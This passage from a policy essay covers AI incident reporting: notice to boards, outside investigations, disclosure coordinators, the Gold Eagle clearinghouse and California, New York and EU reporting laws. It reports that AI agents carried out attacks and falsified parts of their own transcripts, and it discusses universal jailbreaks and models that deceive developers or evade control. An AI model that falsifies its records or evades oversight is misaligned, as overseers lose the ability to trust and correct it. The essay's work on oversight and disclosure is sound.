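A board can't run the first 24 hours of a case, because its members may take a day to gather and few of them could judge a jailbreak. They can still deter executives from casually overruling the graders if they are notified automatically. A rule could require the company to notify the board's safety committee of every critical grade and every signed decision to launch despite one. OpenAI already has such a committee. General oversight without automatic notice is weaker, because management can choose what the committee sees.

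#### Channels for staff

Employees often know about a problem before any formal process records it. OpenAI's disclosure procedure lets them raise it, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The appeal ends there, with executives who may have wanted to keep the incident quiet. A right to appeal to the board committee, with protection against dismissal, would be more useful.

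OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's wider process for severe risks. Incidents can enter this process through automated monitors, staff or users, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The framework's risk assessments cover models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases models it uses internally, so an employee worried about an unreleased research model may be unsure which procedure applies.

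A staff channel can only pass on warnings that someone has noticed, so in July it would have helped just with the signs that employees saw and failed to act on.

#### Outside investigators

OpenAI brought in outside investigators within ten days of identifying its models as the attackers. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in their draft. An internal team might have found it harder to insist on more complete records.

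They also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A triage team that reads only an agent's own transcript could miss this, so it should compare the transcript with network logs that the agent cannot edit.

But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It defined the dates that METR could examine, could remove any non-public information, and limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts of agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation also excluded how OpenAI had handled the incident. The report is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but it gives almost no evidence of when staff noticed, whom they told or why it took so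 long. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for those questions.

METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Like a grader inside the company, METR needs the goodwill of those it is judging.

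METR wants later investigations to look for the cause of a model's misconduct in its training and check whether the developer's planned fixes address it, according to The Decoder. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts. Both would be more useful if they also covered the company's response. Investigators could ask for the time of each alert, the name of each person who received it, and what that person was authorised to do. Such records reveal few technical secrets, so there is less reason to leave them out.

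#### Published figures on time to fix

Regularly published figures would let outsiders compare companies without waiting for a disaster, but a single average is easy to distort. Suppose a company receives ten severe reports, fixes eight in five days each, and leaves two open for 200 days. Its average time to fix is five days because the average excludes the two open reports. A useful table would include the number of reports still open and the age of the oldest.

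A company should start timing when a report arrives, because if it starts at confirmation, it can improve its figures by confirming slowly. It can also improve them by grading fewer reports as severe, which is another reason for outside checks on low grades. Companies should also publish a separate figure for each stage. If OpenAI had published only the 15 minutes its monitors took in September, readers would have concluded that the process worked well, without knowing that the agent's job ran for another two hours after a person started looking at the alert.

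## Coordinators that pass reports between companies and agencies

A company's own team can restrict only its own model. Suppose the university laboratory that got expert-level plans from one public model for changing a harmless virus tries three other models and gets similar results. Four developers now need the report. People outside the AI industry need it too, because a filter on a chatbot doesn't stop a DNA supplier from filling a dangerous order, and the supplier can tighten its checks only if someone tells it what to look for.

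A coordinator, or clearinghouse, saves the laboratory from finding all these people itself. Ten AI companies would need 80 secure contacts to reach eight government agencies directly, but only 18 contacts are needed if everyone goes through a coordinator. The coordinator may also notice that vague reports from three companies describe the same ability, and it can ask everyone to hold publication until all of them are ready. However, everyone then depends on one more body, and defenders lose time if it misjudges a report or takes a day to open it.

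### A 2024 plan for dangerous capabilities

The most detailed plan comes from O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research groups, and adapted the disclosure process for software vulnerabilities to abilities that developers discover in their models. Their "dual-use capabilities" are roughly what other writers call dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. They took the definition from a US executive order, and many of the experts called it too vague. A company that can't tell which capabilities count may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because it doubts that the law would protect it.

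The process starts when a finder reports a problem to the developer and the coordinator. The finder may work for the developer, a testing group such as METR or a government, or may work independently. The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger the report describes and send the report to the defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. Defenders include agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and firms that make DNA to order.

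Defenders would belong to standing working groups, one for each kind of danger, so that the coordinator could send a report to a whole group at once. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively assign biological weapons to the Department of Health and Human Services, cyberattacks to CISA, and nuclear weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration. No federal agency is clearly responsible for models that copy themselves to other computers, so the coordinator would handle that risk itself. Threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

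They prefer a decision tree like SSVC to a numerical score like CVSS for deciding what to do with each report. They also want rough numbers for the tree's categories, because one agency might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

All this gives defenders time, which helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once a developer has published the weights and news of the capability is out, the extra time no longer helps. A warning is therefore far more useful before a model's release than after it.

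### Who would report, and what

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to report their test results by a deadline. They pointed to a 2022 US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident to CISA, and to guidelines that give federal agencies one hour.

Everyone else would report voluntarily, through an online form or a whistleblowing channel staffed by people who understand AI. If Congress did not pass such a law, the coordinator could sign agreements with individual companies instead. The company would promise to provide complete information, and the agencies would promise to keep it confidential, use it only for agreed purposes and notify the coordinator at once of any leak. The Department of Homeland Security already uses agreements of this kind.

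A developer's report would contain:

- the developer's name and a standard identifier for the model
- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is
- all the dangerous-capability tests run during training and before release, with their results and scope
- current and planned safeguards, including the company's incident response plan
- the computing power used for training, the type of chips and their location

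A report to the coordinator would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques. The coordinator doesn't need these to sort the report, and a thief could use them to build a competing system.

The list suits developers much better than outsiders. The university laboratory doesn't know where the company trained the model or what safeguards it plans. The laboratory can describe the software it connected to the model, the tasks it set and how its specialists judged the answers, so it needs a form closer to FLARE-AI's.

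O'Brien and colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimated that a staff of 15 could handle them for $8 million. That is $80,000 a report if there are 100 and $8,000 if there are 1,000. Either is a fair price for checking a warning about a new pathogen, but no government could spend that much on every software bug, so the researchers kept the scope narrow. A Senate roadmap from the same year suggested looking into a centre for AI risks in general, but they worried that such a centre would receive too many reports to respond quickly to the worst ones.

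They also suggest giving known companies and evaluators an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue. This would usually save time, but the laboratory would have no signature, so its report might wait behind less important ones.

### The gaps the plan was meant to fill

| Gap | Problem in 2024 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests may miss dangers, and experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous | Pay for government testers |
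| Reporting | Finders fear leaks, prosecution or retaliation, and don't know whom to tell | Legal protection and one clear place to report |
| Coordination | No US agency has the task and the resources to pass reports on | A coordinator, preferably inside government |
| Defence | Nobody clearly owns some risks, such as a model that evades control | Working groups with named lead agencies |

Some legal obstacles to reporting arise from the testing itself. A tester who asks a model about warheads might receive an answer that happens to match a nuclear secret, which could expose the tester to prosecution under espionage laws. A chemist who wants to prove that a model can design a controlled drug may have to make the drug, which is a crime. Few finders will take such risks to file a voluntary report, so a coordinator would need either the power to protect them or a government laboratory willing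 to verify their findings.

The plan addresses evaluation least. O'Brien and colleagues say they don't try to solve that problem and assume that tests will improve. Two years later, Anthropic still found its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgements on earlier models. A coordinator would have received the same uncertain evidence, along with the company's reasons for interpreting it one way.

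### Choosing a host agency

The coordinator needs technical expertise, the trust of companies and agencies, independence and very good security. O'Brien and colleagues list four possible hosts without choosing one. A shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. BIS already received reports on dangerous capabilities from developers, and it understood AI chips.

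That choice has looked worse since June 2026, when Commerce used export-control powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that reported a dangerous capability to BIS would be giving evidence to the office that can cut off its customers. The US AI Safety Institute seemed safer in 2024 because its parent, NIST, is not a regulator. But the institute is now CAISI, and the head of export controls cited its work in defending the Fable 5 order. Companies now have less reason to see it as separate from enforcement.

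The Department of Energy has national laboratories that can test models on classified subjects, but the office that O'Brien and colleagues considered there was much smaller than the others. CISA already shares information about cyber threats with companies and other agencies, and its parent department also works on defence against biological and nuclear attack. CISA is probably the best of the four today, because it can't take a model off the market. Its weakness is that its vulnerability team already has a heavy caseload.

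### What no longer holds

The 2024 plan built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS received its reports because of the order, so the revocation removed the main argument for BIS. Kraprayoon and colleagues had foreseen that the order might be revoked and proposed voluntary agreements as a fallback. Some states now impose their own reporting duties.

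Some of the proposed defenders have also closed. O'Brien and colleagues assigned the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to their proposed working group on deception and manipulation. The center closed in December 2024, and the Attorney General disbanded the task force two months later. The group would now start with fewer people who know the subject.

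Despite these changes, Congress could still implement the basic design by funding a coordinator and naming the lead agencies. But it would have to create a new reporting duty rather than strengthen an existing one.

### The two worked examples

In the first of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become far better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the results alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find vulnerabilities in several industries so that the owners of the affected systems can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

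Much of this scenario happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself, through Project Glasswing. The scenario's happy ending looks optimistic because defenders had only about four months before OpenAI's Astra raised similar concerns, and many of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported are still open. A coordinator can warn power grid owners sooner, but it can't give them a year if rivals catch up in months, and it doesn't supply engineers to install the patches.

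In the biology scenario, each version of a tool that designs viruses produces a larger share of designs that would work. Academic researchers test the newest version before release and get dangerous results. They tell the company, which has to tell the coordinator. If the company doesn't, the researchers can use the whistleblowing channel. The coordinator sends the report to the departments responsible for defence and health, and a military laboratory checks the finding by experiment.

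DNA suppliers usually screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, but the tool can design a sequence that works the same way and looks different. Suppliers and researchers would therefore have to develop screening based on what a sequence does. The developer might limit the tool to people at recognised institutions, and vaccine researchers could use the tool themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the tool attach a signed certificate to each design, recording what the user asked for, and that DNA suppliers demand to see it. This would catch a careless user, but an attacker could claim to have designed the sequence by hand or use another tool. In the scenario, many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Suppliers would still depend on better screening unless they demanded certificates for every order, which would burden much ordinary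 research.

The experimental check is harder to justify than CISA's tests in the cyber scenario. Running a hacking model on an isolated network harms nobody, but making a new pathogen to see whether it is dangerous creates the danger described in the report. The laboratory would therefore have to use harmless stand-ins, which would leave some doubt about the result.

### Later designs

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route reports of flaws in general-purpose AI to everyone affected. FLARE-AI's form now does part of this by letting a finder choose who receives a report. But the form can't be used to call a company that ignores a report, or to work out whether two finders have reported the same flaw.

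Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The researcher with the five-company biology jailbreak would report it once, to the clearinghouse, which would have no product to protect and would deal with the companies. Unless Anthropic and OpenAI changed their NDAs, the researcher would need their consent before talking to the clearinghouse.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is progress, since in 2024 O'Brien and colleagues could not tell whether the Forum would become a place to share test results. The agreement needs no new law, and engineers at competing companies can probably understand each other's reports faster than an agency could. But it does little for companies outside the Forum, such as DNA suppliers and power companies,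 which are not AI developers. A finder also cannot require a member to share a report.

CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would test jailbreaks themselves, which is much more than passing on messages. It would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no shared test results. Hersman's proposed AI threat fusion center is named after the fusion centres where US police and intelligence agencies pool what they know about threats. Pooling information is most useful when the danger depends on who is trying to misuse a model, because a developer or an academic finder is unlikely to know that.

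The table compares the main designs with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the US government opened in July 2026.

| Design | Host | Scope | Powers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities | A US agency | Dangerous capabilities | Developers would have to report; agencies would respond | $8 million a year proposed |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | A new central body | Flaws in general-purpose AI | Would route reports | None yet |
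| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | An independent third party | Jailbreaks | Would manage most of the disclosure process | None yet |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | An industry body | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Members share with one another | Member companies |
| CNAS process | CAISI and the NSA | Jailbreaks | Would reproduce, compare and grade them | No separate budget yet |
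| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Software vulnerabilities found with AI | Checks, ranks and passes on reports; cannot order repairs | Existing federal resources |

Different reports suit different kinds of coordinator. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models is well suited to an independent clearinghouse, because finders are likely to trust it and the companies can fix the problem themselves. A report that a model has a new ability to design pathogens should go to a government coordinator, which can reach health agencies and handle classified evidence. The two coordinators would need an agreement on transferring cases, since a jailbreak report can turn out to reveal a dangerous capability.

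### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle handles flaws in ordinary software that people have found with the help of AI. It was not built to handle flaws in AI models. Its scope covers a hole that Claude finds in a program that runs a water plant, but not a jailbreak that makes Claude describe a pathogen.

President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government's action against Fable 5. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) places the instruction in Section 2(d) and dates the launch to 14 July. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order names six officials as members: the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. It directs them to stop organisations from scanning the same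 software twice, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches.

The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) manage the clearinghouse, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). At the launch, however, officials had not specified who would run it from day to day or how they would protect the data, SC Media reported in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. The industry partners were also unnamed.

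Much of the coordination system existed before the order. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, runs a platform called VINCE, where a finder, the affected vendors and the coordinator can work on a case together. CISA uses VINCE as its main tool for coordinated disclosure. The institute also helped the government build the part of Gold Eagle that receives reports, according to The Record.

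A report passes through roughly these steps:

1. An AI developer or an infrastructure company submits vulnerabilities that it has found with AI.
2. Gold Eagle checks them and removes duplicates.
3. The confirmed vulnerabilities go through VINCE to the vendors that can fix them.
4. Gold Eagle helps to decide which repairs are urgent and to get the patches to agencies and companies.

CISA tells people with ordinary vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE, and anyone under attack to use the existing incident channels. In August it described Gold Eagle as "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale", in a statement quoted in GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

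A coordinator that removes duplicates could save maintainers a lot of work. Suppose five AI companies scan the same program and each finds 40 vulnerabilities, 30 that all five find and 10 that no other company finds. The maintainers would receive 200 reports without a coordinator and 80 with one. If the companies agreed in advance that only one would scan the program, they would save computing power too, but the maintainers would not learn of the 40 vulnerabilities that only the other four would have found.

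Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it can't force an AI company to submit its findings, a vendor to write a patch or a hospital to install it. CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies, and a directive that followed the executive order pushes them to first repair the vulnerabilities that pose the most demonstrable risk. Private companies may follow the same guidance but generally don't have to.

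There is little public evidence of results. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures. Wiley Rein's September review gives none either. Useful figures would be the number of reports received, the share that proved valid, the number that reached a vendor, and the time until a patch was available.

The law might allow the government to extend the system to AI models. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a security control. A jailbreak arguably fits, if a model's safeguards count as a security control. But CISA's authority concerns vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, so the case is stronger for a jailbreak that helps people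 hack power stations than for one that helps with biology. A dangerous capability that anyone can use without getting past a safeguard doesn't fit the definition.

### Critics of Gold Eagle

The White House promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts considered such promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* described the clearinghouse as "CISA with some extra bits".

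Gold Eagle's resemblance to the old system is partly a strength, because vendors already know VINCE and a separate platform would have forced them to watch two queues. CISA says Gold Eagle should supplement, not replace, existing efforts by companies and volunteers. The complaint is stronger when it concerns funding. The White House says Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authorities and resources, and CISA's team was already busy before the program opened.

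A more serious criticism is that the programme speeds up the wrong stage. Companies can already find vulnerabilities faster than anyone can repair them. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the vulnerabilities Mythos had found. In the week before they wrote, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA all had outages, which suggests that hurried patches are breaking things. If so, sending out confirmed vulnerabilities faster could make matters worse.

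The best reply is that a coordinator can also tell people which vulnerabilities can wait. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". If a bank can safely postpone 900 of 1,000 patches until its normal maintenance period, it has time to test the other 100 properly. Gold Eagle should therefore publish how many vulnerabilities it advised people to postpone, and how many of those vulnerabilities attackers later exploited.

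Gold Eagle is also an American programme, but other countries share the problem it addresses, since a hospital in Leeds may run the same software as one in Ohio. Foreign organisations may hesitate to report unfixed vulnerabilities to a body that includes the Pentagon. O'Brien and colleagues left other countries' systems for later research. There is some international cooperation on methods. The day after the launch, CISA and the NSA issued guidance on best practices with British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

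### A collection of unfixed flaws

Any coordinator that keeps reports is an attractive target, because a thief who breaks in can learn the weaknesses of every company the reports cover. Collections of software vulnerabilities carry the same risk. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and within weeks attackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

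The number of unfixed flaws a coordinator has on file depends on how long repairs take. A coordinator that receives 1,000 reports a year holds about 250 unfixed flaws at any time if each takes 90 days to fix, and about 80 if each takes 30 days. Faster repairs therefore also leave fewer reports of unfixed flaws for a thief to steal.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort reports, and classify that information by sensitivity. FLARE-AI goes further and keeps no copy of a report unless the finder wants it to. A coordinator can't do that, because it has to compare reports to spot duplicates. It could store a description of each flaw and leave the working prompt or exploit with the finder until a tester needs it. Dangerous capabilities are the hardest case, because a capability may have no fix, and then its report stays in the collection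 permanently.

### Sharing with rivals

O'Brien and colleagues found that AI companies didn't share test results with one another mainly because they feared that trade secrets would leak and didn't know whether sharing would break antitrust law. US authorities said in 2014 that exchanging information about cyber threats would not normally raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a report on a new capability is more delicate, because a competitor can also learn from it how good an unreleased model is.

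A coordinator can remove some of that information. It can tell three companies that a technique defeats a certain kind of filter without naming the company whose filter failed. This works less well in a small industry, where engineers can often guess which company it was. To address antitrust concerns, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for sharing safety information, or a letter in which the Federal Trade Commission promises not to act.

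The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information about cyber threats some protection on liability, antitrust and confidentiality. A senior official told The Record that the Act made Gold Eagle possible. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised companies to look at contracts and other safeguards in case it lapsed. A programme that needs companies to trust it for years shouldn't depend on a law that could expire a few months after the programme's launch. The Act deals with cyber threats, so it probably wouldn't protect a company that reports that its model can help design a pathogen.

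Since June, companies have also had to worry that competitors could use reports to get their models restricted. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led within a day to an order that took a competitor's product off the market. Amazon may have acted in good faith, but another company might not. A coordinator could make such misuse less tempting by testing every report about a competitor's model before passing it to anyone with the power to restrict the model, and by showing the developer the evidence at the same time. Testing could delay the response to an emergency by a few hours, so the coordinator would need testers on call.

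### When a government keeps a flaw for itself

Governments use vulnerabilities as well as fix them. An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw in a foreign ministry's software may be able to read the ministry's files until someone patches it. US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor about a vulnerability or keep it secret. They long kept the process itself secret, but published its charter in 2017. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) welcomed the publication. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) argued that the process still lacked accountability, transparency and public trust.

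In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the large number of vulnerabilities now found with AI requires the United States to change how it decides which ones to keep secret. Daniel was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, so he knows the process firsthand. He and Healey recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor.

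Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if someone else finds it. If the chance of that is 1% a month, it is about 11% over a year, and an agency might accept the risk in return for valuable intelligence. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%, and an agency that keeps the flaw secret is more likely than not leaving its own country's systems open to somebody else. The real rates are uncertain and differ between products, but it is fairly clear that AI raises them, because attackers can point similar models at the same code.

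AI also makes each secret vulnerability less valuable to keep, since an agency that discloses one can find a replacement more easily. It would be reckless for an agency to keep more of them instead, on the grounds that each will last only a few weeks, if they are in software that hospitals and power companies use and can't patch overnight.

According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, critics want the participating bodies to be identified, the private sector to have a seat, standards for assessment to be agreed, and vulnerabilities to be kept for shorter periods and reviewed more often while they are kept. More frequent review best suits the choice between keeping and disclosing a vulnerability, because a decision that was sensible in January may be wrong by March if a new model has come out since.

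The NSA's director is one of the officials whom the order put in charge of Gold Eagle, so companies may reasonably ask what happens to the vulnerabilities they submit. The risk is smaller than it first appears, because a company that reports a flaw can still tell the vendor itself, and officials can't hide the flaw from a vendor that already has a case open in VINCE. The agency has much more freedom with flaws that it finds alone. The greatest danger in the clearinghouse is that officials could use a flaw before the vendor hears of it, or find reasons to delay disclosure. A published rule that every confirmed vulnerability goes to the vendor within, say, three days would remove most of that danger. Any exception would require a senior official's signature and a later report to Congress.

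If the NSA tests jailbreaks, as CNAS proposes, they need the same rule. The agency might want to keep a useful jailbreak to itself, particularly one for a foreign developer's model, and may be able to use it without leaving a trace the developer would recognise. Finders and developers would have more reason to accept the NSA's expertise if CAISI received each report first and sent it to the developer before the NSA began testing.

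## Laws that require companies to report

A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle can pass on only what companies choose to send it. California and the European Union require AI developers to report some events, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, so they usually don't cover a jailbreak that nobody has misused or an alarming test result.

### What each law requires

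The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Forkast. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The current text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to assess people's creditworthiness. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply.

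| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers of the systems |
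| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office in some cases |
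| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

Both state laws also require the developer to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must report it to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

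SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

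A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

This means SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report the theft of Claude Mythos 5's weights until somebody was hurt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies SB 53's definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Uniform rules make compliance easier, but if one state's law doesn't cover an event, the others probably won't either.

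The EU's threshold for harm is much lower. A serious incident includes one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also covers harm that a company reasonably suspects its model caused (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The Code gives companies two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other harm. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days (BCLP). The law firm Latham & Watkins complains that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

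The EU has delayed the reporting duty for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which was published on 24 July 2026 according to Paul, Weiss. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and direct serious-incident reports to that office. A developer such as OpenAI could then report to one office instead of up to 27 national authorities.

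The American fines are small for the companies that face them. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Smaller developers must also report, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for later violations, but the amendment cut them by 90%. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

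New York is still building the office that will receive reports, which made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers can already register there, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

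### Waiting for harm

Suppose a developer learns in March that a jailbreak can get a model to give usable help with a pathogen, and someone uses that help in September. A law that covers only incidents would not require a report until September. If the law also covered vulnerabilities, the developer would have to report in March, when it could still fix the flaw and health agencies could prepare.

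SB 53 collects some information before harm occurs. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The word "any" weakens this requirement. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company required to report its assessments, but not to meet a minimum standard for them, has a reason to do fewer or make them less rigorous.

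SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they warn the government of a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The company itself need not report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and the law does not protect outside evaluators.

The United States once had a broader federal reporting duty. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or software exploits,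 or replicate itself. They had to report this even if the model had not harmed anyone. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect this information quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

No equivalent federal duty replaced it. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The state laws kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the duty to report test results during development. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal incident rule instead of the state rule, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

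### Three reports under the laws

| Report | California | New York, from January | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak with no known misuse | No duty | No duty at present | No incident report; perhaps an updated risk report under the Code |
| A dangerous test result in an unreleased model | No incident report; perhaps a later summary | Same | Usually nothing until release |
| An agent that enters an outside company's system during a test | Officials said no in the Hugging Face case; arguable | Untested | Uncertain; five days under the Code if the rules reach the test |

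#### The jailbreak

A universal jailbreak fits none of SB 53's four descriptions, because nobody has been harmed and a user, not the model, is deceiving the developer's safeguards. Even if a poisoner used the jailbreak to injure ten people, the harm would probably still fall below the catastrophic threshold, and the developer would not have lost control of the model in the usual sense. Under EU rules, serious harm to one of the ten could trigger a report.

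The Code also commits companies to update a model's risk report if something materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. A jailbreak that defeats the main biology safeguard could do that, though a narrow one probably would not. The company makes the first judgement about whether an update is needed.

State law can create a reporting duty indirectly. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and California can fine them if they don't. If a company's framework said "we will notify officials of universal jailbreaks within a day," that promise would be enforceable, but the company could choose to leave it out.

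The state laws settle one dispute about capability gain. They exclude risks from information only if that information is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same weapons instructions.

#### The test result

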